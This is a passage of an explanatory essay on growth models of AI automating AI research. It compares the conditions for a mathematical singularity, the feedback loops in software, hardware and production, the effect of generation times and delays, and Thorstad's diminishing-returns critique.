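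λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only about 52 percent.

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29 percent if the number of researchers stays the same.

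A fixed team of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has done so. For the percentage growth rate of A to stay constant, the gain from more researchers has to cancel the loss from harder ideas. That happens when A grows r = λ/β times as fast as L, where r is the returns to research. If r is 0.5, a research workforce growing at 4 percent a year yields technology growing at 2 percent.

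Now let AI do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply, and let C be the amount of computing power. The number of researchers is no longer set by births and universities. It is

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, everything in front of the last A is a constant too, and what remains is the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^p with

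p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Better software supplies more researchers, but growth accelerates only if they outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, they narrowly do. Each doubling of A makes research 52 percent faster, while the added difficulty reduces the growth rate by 29 percent. Together, these effects raise the percentage growth rate by about 7 percent, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite.

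Ord's r is the growth exponent p, not the returns to research, λ/β. The two cross 1 together, but their values otherwise differ. The table shows both, along with the time to the singularity for software whose efficiency initially doubles every year.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 29 |
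| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | never (exponential) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | never (slower than exponential) |

The second and third rows have the same r, yet one singularity takes twice as long to arrive as the other. An estimate of r can show whether the model has a singularity, but calculating the date also requires the value of λ or β, because p − 1 equals β(r − 1).

The research institute Epoch AI used the same substitution to frame its measurements of software progress. Its paper *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the analyst Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" when r is above 1 and "fizzle" when it is below. Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI also warns that the model includes only thinking, while AI research also needs experiments, and the computing power for them could become a bottleneck.

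The threshold does not depend on how capable the AI is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition in a different way, by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, the change to self-amplifying growth need not happen at any particular level of capability. It can also happen across an industry before it happens within any one company, because if laboratories learn from each other's improvements, their combined feedback can be strong enough even when no single laboratory's is.

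### What counts as more researchers

Because A measures efficiency, the explosion in this model is in the amount of labour. As software needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of a researcher who is no more intelligent than before. Ord regards the result as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent whenever that worked better, and the best approach would presumably combine the two.

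The opposite worry is that the model overstates how well more researchers can substitute for more talented ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on the standard assumptions, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, because a million students might clean up a lot of code without having his ideas.

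The remedy proposed there is to split AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Gains in efficiency act like adding more automated researchers, while gains in capability let them do new kinds of work. A singularity remains possible under this account, but it depends on progress in both. A laboratory whose AI is extremely efficient at three quarters of its tasks might still have to wait for people to do the rest.

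Solomonoff would have disputed the value of λ instead. In an afterthought to his article, he argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive. He reasoned that human scientists can share only limited information through speech, whereas the parts of one large machine have rapid access to everything the other parts are thinking. If he was right, λ for AI could be above 1, outside the range that Jones considered, and a singularity could happen even if ideas got harder to find quite fast. No one has measured λ for a community of artificial researchers. The values in use come from human researchers, who duplicate some of each other's work.

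### More chips and more money

The derivation of p held computing power constant. Epoch AI rightly calls this conservative, because companies buy more chips every year and could also use AI to improve them.

Growing computing power can sustain rapid software progress even if it simply follows its own trend. Suppose r is 0.8, so that software's growth rate would fall if computing power stayed fixed, and C grows at a steady exponential rate. In the equation, A then settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of C, here four times as fast. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If that continued, with AI doing all the research and nothing else in the way, software efficiency would double in under two months, but this would still not be a singularity. At r = 1 exactly, the percentage growth rate of A would itself rise exponentially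 along with C, so A would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite on every date.

If r is below 1, a singularity requires AI progress to speed up the growth of computing power too. AI could do this by designing better chips, or by making the economy richer so that companies can afford more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines all these loops in one model. It came out in May as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and his co-authors Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek are economists. Korinek did the research at the University of Virginia and has since moved to the Anthropic Institute, which is part of one of the companies whose future the model describes.

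The model covers research on AI software, research on computing hardware, and general research that makes the rest of the economy more productive. AI does some share of the tasks in each, and of the work of producing goods and services. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one kind of research helps the others, because better software and cheaper hardware mean more AI workers, who can work in any of these areas. In the economic feedback loop, more AI workers and better technology raise output, and companies reinvest part of that output in more computing power.

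In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

A slightly simplified version of the condition can be calculated by hand. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, each feedback loop produces some further increase in AI labour. When these increases add up to more than 1 percent, each round starts from a larger gain than the last, and growth explodes.

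The calculation represents diminishing returns in each kind of research as the percentage increase in research effort needed to improve the technology by 1 percent (1/r). Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the general economy. By these figures, hardware research has by far the highest returns, because a 1 percent increase in effort eventually improves chips by 5 percent.

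Let f be the share of tasks that AI does. In software research, 1 percent more AI labour increases research effort by f percent, which makes software f percent better. In hardware research, the same increase makes hardware 5f percent better. In general research, it raises output by only about 0.32f percent at first, but richer companies then buy more buildings and ordinary machines, which raises output again. If workers receive about 60 percent of national income, the eventual gain in output is about 0.54f percent. AI workers who produce goods and services add another f percent to output in the long run. Higher output pays for proportionately more computing power, so all four gains lead to more AI labour.

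| Where AI does the work | Diminishing returns | Strength of the loop if AI does every task |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | about 0.5 |
| Production | – | 1 |

If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the total is about 7.5f, which passes 1 when f reaches 13 percent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the total is 6f and the threshold is 17 percent. If it works only in hardware research, the threshold is 20 percent. If it works only in software research, the total reaches 1, the borderline case of steady exponential growth, only when AI does every task.

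These are the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report, and they are startlingly low. Most of the reason is the 5 for hardware. If research on chips paid off half as well as it has in the past, the 13 percent would become about 20. (The authors' summary puts a task in hardware research at about ten times the weight of a task in producing final goods. By the values in the table the ratio is five, and ten is roughly the ratio to general research.)

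In an earlier review, Trammell and Korinek are more guarded about research. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. The table is consistent with this for research in general, since a loop of strength 0.5 dies away. Hardware research is the exception, and the newer model treats it as a separate sector.

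Growth would also pick up well before the threshold. If a gain of 1 produces a further gain of s, which in turn produces s², and so on, the total gain is 1/(1 − s). That total is 2 when s is one half and 10 when s is nine tenths, so most of the increase comes as s gets close to 1. In the full model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating another 5 percentage points makes growth explosive.

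### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI. When AI does all the software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum, which puts it exactly at the borderline. The full strengths of the other loops total about 6.5, and 5 percent of that adds another 0.33. Without that addition, growth in this model would be exponential and there would be no singularity.

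The result is just as sensitive to the figure for software. Suppose that improving software by 1 percent takes 1.5 percent more research effort, instead of 1 percent. The software loop then has a strength of 0.67, and the sum comes to 0.99, which is too low for a singularity. Nobody can currently rule that out. In work with Daniel Eth, Davidson gave 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for the returns to software research. Both 0.67 and 1.5 are well inside that range, and a value of 1.5 would bring the sum to 1.83.

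The simulation also assumes that a slow human task never holds up the rest, which rules out the bottlenecks that many economists consider the main obstacle to explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the six-year figure doesn't account for bottlenecks. They call their overall result "a statement about possibility" and add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to diverge. At 14 percent automation, for example, the sum would be about 1.06, and the growth statistics might not look unusual for a long time.

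The model turns a vague question into measurable ones. Someone who doubts the conclusion can now say which number they think is wrong, whether it is the returns to chip research, the share of tasks that AI can do without help, or the ease with which AI labour substitutes for people.

### Forethought's odds

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) tries to estimate how likely a similar set of loops is to speed up progress once AI does all the work of improving AI. By its test, progress accelerates if output doubles more than once when the total input doubles.

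The software loop covers training methods, synthetic data, better use of computing power while a model runs, and anything else that doesn't need new chips. Forethought puts r for software at around 1, possibly slightly higher, and gives this loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself.

The chip technology loop covers the design work done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Forethought estimates r for this loop through a series of rough adjustments. Past data suggest an r of about 5, counting all the inputs to chip research. Thinking accounts for perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, which brings r down to 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable models, which might double r to 6. The easiest discoveries are made first, which lowers it to perhaps 4. It should fall further because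 some experts believe the present kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits. The result is still comfortably above 1, and Forethought gives this loop about a 65 percent chance.

Chip production is the physical loop, in which robots build the factories that make the chips. Doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, which already gives an r of 1. Any improvement they make to robot technology raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Forethought gives this loop about 80 percent.

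As in the network model, the loops' strengths add up. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each would fizzle alone but accelerate together. Forethought gives software and chip technology about a 75 percent chance of sustaining acceleration jointly, and all three loops about 90 percent. These figures would be higher if the loops were independent, because the chance that either software or chip technology was strong enough alone would be at least 82 percent, and the chance that at least one of the three was would be more than 96 percent. Forethought explains that the loops can fail for the same reasons. If extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would weaken, and if extra intelligence did not help much with research, all three would.

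Forethought describes the note as rough. Its percentages are the judgements of people who have worked on the question, not calculations. They leave out regulation, cultural resistance and any deliberate slowdown, so Forethought puts the overall chance of acceleration lower. The ordering of the loops is probably more reliable than the percentages. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start, because it needs robots and factories to be built first. Software could change within weeks, but the returns to research may be too low for progress to accelerate.

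### Does anyone expect infinity?

Hardly anyone expects growth to actually become infinite. Solomonoff, like Ord, expected the equations to break down first. He thought the weak part of his own equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, which had so far required a radically new technology every so often, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years was very likely. He compared the effect to a century of advances, from relativity and the motor car to the digital computer, reaching the public in a single year.

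Chalmers likewise says that the laws of physics prevent speed and intelligence from rising forever. But he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the same process could carry machines far beyond human brains before it ended. He accepts that this might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion whether or not any quantity goes to infinity. Forethought says accelerating growth is always part of an S-curve, because r eventually drops below 1 as a system nears its limits.

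A measure of AI could reach infinity without breaking any physical law. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, which is how long a machine runs on average before it makes a mistake. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at some class of tasks, that number would be infinite, while its percentage of correct answers would be 100. This sort of singularity comes from the choice of scale. It wouldn't make the system better at other tasks, and it isn't what the models of automated research describe.

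Proponents do think a period of hyperbolic growth is possible before the limits take over. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the limits in their model. The explosion they model depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, on the returns to research after that, and on how far software is from the greatest efficiency physically possible. They estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. If effective compute grows tenfold in an ordinary year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would mean at least a thousandfold increase in twelve months.

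## The case for ever faster growth without a singularity

In the models that reach a singularity, AI progress follows a power law and each gain speeds up research immediately. Ord drops both assumptions in his August 2026 paper. Growth can then keep accelerating until it outruns every exponential, yet stay finite on every date. He thinks recursive self-improvement is much more likely to lead to this kind of growth than to a singularity.

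### A test for any growth equation

Economists use power laws because they are convenient, and nobody has shown that AI progress follows one. Ord therefore starts from something more general:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f is any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability, as long as that speed is always above zero. Growth eventually outruns every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises past every fixed level. Reaching infinity at a finite date takes more than that. The test is the same sum of waiting times as for power laws, with f(A) in place of kA^p:

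t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum converges to a finite number, there is a singularity at t*. Otherwise there is none.

For power laws, the two conditions amount to the same thing, since both hold exactly when p is above 1. They come apart for f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit. But the waiting times add up to log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is

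A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This is a double exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and t is in years, A is about 520 after one year, 25 million after two, 10^20 after three and 10^55 after four. A remains finite after any number of years.

The difference is how quickly the doubling times shrink. Under a power law with p above 1, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so their sum is finite. With A log A, each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite.

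### Moravec's equations and the 2003 exchange

Moravec (1999) had looked for this boundary years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, which modelled computers that produce the knowledge used to build faster computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which gives a singularity. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Progress is only exponential if computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, but there is still a singularity if it grows as the square of knowledge. The boundary had to lie between these two cases, where Moravec found the equations too hard to handle. He guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate.

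Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed the mathematics in 2003. That October, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved several equations whose solutions grow only slightly faster than an exponential. The table compares four of his cases. In each, x starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year.

| Years elapsed | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² | dx/dt = x² |
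|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8,100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10^43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | – | – |
| 5 | 148 | 10^64 | – | – |

Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. The resulting curve is far above the hyperbola in the last column before both reach infinity. Ord shows that such a curve outgrows every hyperbola, although less of its growth happens in the final instant.

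Moravec could get even closer to the boundary. Multiplying by a further factor, the logarithm of the logarithm, gives a triple exponential. Multiplying again by the logarithm of that factor gives a quadruple exponential, and so on. None of these has a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 creates one.

Kurzweil preferred the A log A form, according to Ord, because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil could not see how anyone would get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He repeated the point in the *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, and added that the trends so far matched a double exponential. Ord had worked out the same form himself before he found the exchange.

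The world's finite size is a weak reason to prefer one curve to the other, because a double exponential soon becomes impossible too. The one that starts at 10 passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in under four and a half years. Neither curve can hold forever, so we can't use Kurzweil's argument to decide which one fits better while growth lasts.

His other argument, about network effects, is better because it includes a mechanism. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers. If each learns a little from the others' work, each one's output might rise with log A, and their combined output would be proportional to A log A.

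But even this mechanism is sensitive to small changes in the rule. If crowding or harder ideas changed it to A^0.9 log A, the percentage growth rate would rise only until there were about 22,000 researchers and then fall. A rule of A^1.1 log A would produce a singularity. Ord says that if real feedback were instantaneous, he would regard this middle zone as little more than an interesting footnote.

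### How long one round takes

Feedback takes time in any physical system. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its own loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. Listeners hardly notice the steps, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. The delay between steps is much longer in AI research, because someone has to have an idea, test it and train a model that uses it before there is a better AI researcher to have the next idea.

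Ord calls the time taken to go round the loop once the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Two examples show why the generation time matters so much.

In a hypothetical fixed loop, every generation takes six months. A starts at 2 and grows by A squared each generation, reaching 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In a hypothetical shrinking loop, the first generation also takes six months, but each later one takes half as long as the one before, and A grows by only 1 each generation.

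| Rounds completed | Time elapsed, fixed loop | A, fixed loop | Time elapsed, shrinking loop | A, shrinking loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 months | 3 |
| 2 | 1 year | 42 | 9 months | 4 |
| 3 | 18 months | 1,806 | 10.5 months | 5 |
| 4 | 2 years | 3.3 million | 11.25 months | 6 |
| 20 | 10 years | a number with about 427,000 digits | 30 seconds short of 1 year | 22 |

The fixed loop never reaches infinity, however long it runs, because each round adds a finite amount and only 20 rounds fit into ten years. But the same rule written as a continuous equation would reach infinity after three months, before the first round had finished.

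With the shrinking loop, A does reach infinity after exactly one year, because the rounds take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months. Infinitely many rounds fit into that year, and each adds 1 to A, so A passes every finite number. This is an odd sort of explosion, since A is still only 22 with half a minute left.

Ord proves that a feedback loop has a singularity if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time *and* the gains from those rounds add up without bound. He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox of a runner who must cover infinitely many ever shorter distances.

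Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop whose nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, while every generation multiplies A by 2^A. Despite the enormous gains, there is no singularity, because the generation times have no finite sum. He then shortens the nth generation slightly, to 1/n^1.01 of the first, and cuts the gain to 1/n. This loop does have a singularity, which would come after just over 100 months if the first generation took a month.

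Doubling time is easy to confuse with generation time, but it also depends on how much each round adds. In the fixed loop, the doubling time falls from 3.8 months in the first round to 2.1 in the second, 1.1 in the third and just over two weeks in the fourth. It keeps falling towards zero, but the generation time stays at six months and nothing becomes infinite. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, not of a singularity.

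### Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent

Ord shows that a rising growth rate doesn't imply a singularity. Suppose that a measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times as large after a year, but it would be finite on every date. Anyone who assumed a power law would wrongly conclude from the first three months that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

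In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises faster and faster. If monthly growth rates started at 10 and 12.5 percent, they would have to continue at about 17, 25 and 50 percent to follow a hyperbola, which would reach infinity the month after that.

Even a perfect match with those numbers wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming, because that depends on the entire path of growth to infinity, and two growth rules can agree on everything observed so far but differ afterwards. Ord counts a rising growth rate as limited evidence for a singularity. Whether the rate appears to rise can depend on how researchers measure capability. He would also look at how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall.

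### Adding a delay to the standard model

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) takes the Jones equation with AI doing all the research and adds a fixed delay between an improvement and its use by AI researchers. The paper proves that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, no matter how high the returns to research are.

The reason is much the same as in the fixed loop. If the delay is three months, the AI researchers working during any three-month stretch use designs that were either finished before it began or became available during it on a schedule already set. Their abilities are finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time, and there are only finitely many such stretches before any date.

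Li and colleagues used central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). These imply returns to research of about 1.39. Without a delay, software that improves at an initial rate of one doubling every 4.5 months reaches infinity in under 17 months. With a three-month delay, it never reaches infinity, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had become 1,000 times as efficient would be a million times as efficient about six months later, and a trillion times as efficient about six months after that.

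This is Kurzweil's double exponential again, but it no longer depends on a delicate balance, because with a fixed delay any returns to research above 1 produce it. Ord found the same thing for loops that advance in steps of fixed length, which is why he regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a related limit. A small gain in capability leads to a further gain one development cycle later, and the ratio between the two depends on how strong the feedback is. If each gain produces another twice as large, faster research within the cycle can bring the amplification close to one doubling per cycle, but only a shorter cycle can speed it up further.

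### The floor under generation time

A singularity requires generation times to fall quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, could take decades. Designing a better way to train models takes months, although rewriting a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work, can take seconds.

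Each of these loops has steps that must wait for earlier ones to finish. An experiment is useful only once its results are in, and a training run adjusts a model in steps that each build on the one before. Chan and colleagues say that the longest current runs last three months or more, and that hardware improvements usually have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the loops the same way, with the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which needs new factories.

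The fastest loops are the least promising. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the improvements would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. Ord expects every loop to have some minimum length, even if AI can shorten the loop a great deal first.

What happens at that minimum depends on what each round contributes. If every round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes a straight line. If every round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential, and Ord finds this quite plausible. An intelligence explosion would then go through four phases:

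- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady pace.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate climbs.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is steady again, but much faster than before.
- **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S.

An invented example shows how the phases fit together. Suppose each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the first takes a year to build, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, the build times would add up to ten years, ending in a singularity. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. Build times reach this floor after 24 generations and just over nine years, when capability has risen about 17,000-fold. From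 then on, capability grows about 130-fold a year. At ten years, when the singularity would have occurred without the floor, capability is roughly 650,000 times its starting level.

This loop matched the singular model exactly for nine years, until it reached the floor. The model's predictions would have been wrong only after that. Ord accepts that singular models could be useful in this way while generation times are falling.

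An intelligence explosion could plateau long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though people often assume it would continue that far. Ord points out that it could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

These phases fit a little awkwardly with his main conclusion. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth accelerates only until the rounds reach their minimum length, and after that it is exponential. For growth to keep accelerating beyond that point, each round must bring a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the fixed loop above. Ord allows for both, but the mathematics doesn't determine which is more likely, because that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

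He also warns against taking comfort in the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### What defenders of continuous models can reply

The most direct reply is that training runs can get shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that developers can use a doubling of software efficiency to train either a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart model in half the time. By its rough central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. If developers then use a sixth doubling to halve training time, the whole cycle takes half as long as before.

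Retraining therefore slows the acceleration by only about 20 percent, and generation times still fall towards zero. In Ord's terms, both conditions for a singularity hold.

The effect is bigger if automation comes suddenly, before companies have time to shorten their training runs. Forethought also built a simple simulation in which fully automated research begins just after a 100-day training run. With one typical set of numbers, software reaches infinity in about 5 months if better algorithms help at once, and in about 16 months if the AI has to be retrained. With retraining and a 30-day initial run, it takes about 10 months. The simulation still has a singularity because retraining is continuous, with no minimum time before an improvement takes effect.

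This all assumes that training runs can use more and more chips in parallel. Halving the computing needed for a run halves its length only if developers can keep using the same number of chips. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't, and that some other limit would in any case stop AI capabilities from reaching infinity. Forethought and Ord therefore disagree less about whether there is a floor than about how soon the loop would reach it.

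By Forethought's own numbers, this could take a long time. If every six doublings of efficiency halve the cycle, cutting it from 100 days to one takes about 40 doublings, or a trillion-fold gain. Software might well hit other limits before then, in which case a one-day floor would make no difference. But in Forethought's most aggressive scenario, every two doublings halve the cycle, so it reaches one day after only a 10,000-fold gain. The floor therefore matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be the most explosive.

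If each round of research is very short, A can also grow enormously along a hyperbola before the gaps between rounds matter. As a rule of thumb, the continuous equation works well while each round brings a small gain, and fails once a single round would have to multiply A by about 2.7. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.2, the singularity is 7.2 years away. With three-month rounds, the equation fails about 15 months before that date, when A is roughly 6,400 times its starting level. With one-week rounds, it holds until about five weeks before, when A has grown more than two-billion-fold, which for most practical purposes would be hard to tell from a singularity.

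Another reply is that AI can improve without waiting for a new training run. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put many software advances to work almost immediately, and can keep improving an existing model through further training after its main run. The proof by Li and colleagues, however, assumes that all the feedback is delayed. They say it doesn't cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback.

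Whether a fast channel could restore the singularity depends on how well it can replace the slow ones. If quickly improved AI systems could do all the research themselves, training runs would no longer delay growth. But if progress also requires new base models, the fast channel would need returns high enough to produce a singularity with no improvement in anything else. Ord's remark about scaffolds is an argument against returns that high. No channel is instantaneous, since even a change that takes seconds to test has a generation time of seconds.

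A steady stream of new models doesn't remove the delay either. If a company finished a training run every week, its progress would look smooth from outside, but an idea that took three months to get into a model still wouldn't help with the next idea until those three months had passed.

Delays are a bigger problem for models that combine software with hardware. In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the small boost that makes growth explosive rather than exponential comes mostly from chip research. The model applies that boost continuously, but designing chips, building factories and installing the new chips takes years. Only a few rounds of that process could finish before the predicted singularity.

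Outsiders mostly lack the facts needed to judge how much any of this matters. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back an intelligence explosion, or of how well developers could work around them. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

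## The case that diminishing returns and bottlenecks will slow the growth

Ord's delays rule out a singularity but still let growth speed up year after year. Other critics accept that AI could make research faster, perhaps much faster for a while, but expect harder problems, slow steps and scarce resources to stop the growth rate from climbing.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the broadest version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers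 claims like this implausible from the outset, so he thinks they need unusually strong evidence.

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live deeper. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

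Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014 the industry kept to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But by the end of that period, keeping up the same pace took about 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Thorstad argues that handing the work to AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than from whoever is working on it.

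All this is true, but the chip figures can also support the case for explosive growth. At that pace, the number of transistors doubles 21 or 22 times in 43 years, which multiplies it by about three million. By the Jones equation, that gain for 18 times the effort means returns to research of about 5. Davidson and colleagues use the same figure for hardware, and it is the main reason they find that so little automation could make growth explode.

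So diminishing returns alone don't settle the question, and Thorstad agrees. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's article, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that hyperbolic growth can arise even when innovation has strong diminishing returns. Thorstad answered that of course it can, if one assumes strong enough growth elsewhere. He had listed diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, and was asking for an argument good enough to overcome all five together.

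An intelligence explosion needs high returns to last through many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments too weak to show that they will. Chalmers, for instance, points out that a modest advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The chip data have a similar weakness, since they cover a long period but provide little evidence about the next million-fold gain.

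### What 33 million times more transistors bought

Thorstad also doubts that better hardware makes computers proportionately more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in hardware.

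Whether returns appear to diminish depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of chess ability, and nobody knows which one better predicts how useful a system would be as a researcher.

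The models of automated research can also work without any growth in intelligence, since they rely on more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens Chalmers's argument more than it weakens a forecast that AI will multiply the research workforce, because Chalmers imagines machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. People who make the workforce forecast have to explain instead what the extra researchers would do.

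### The tenth that nobody can speed up

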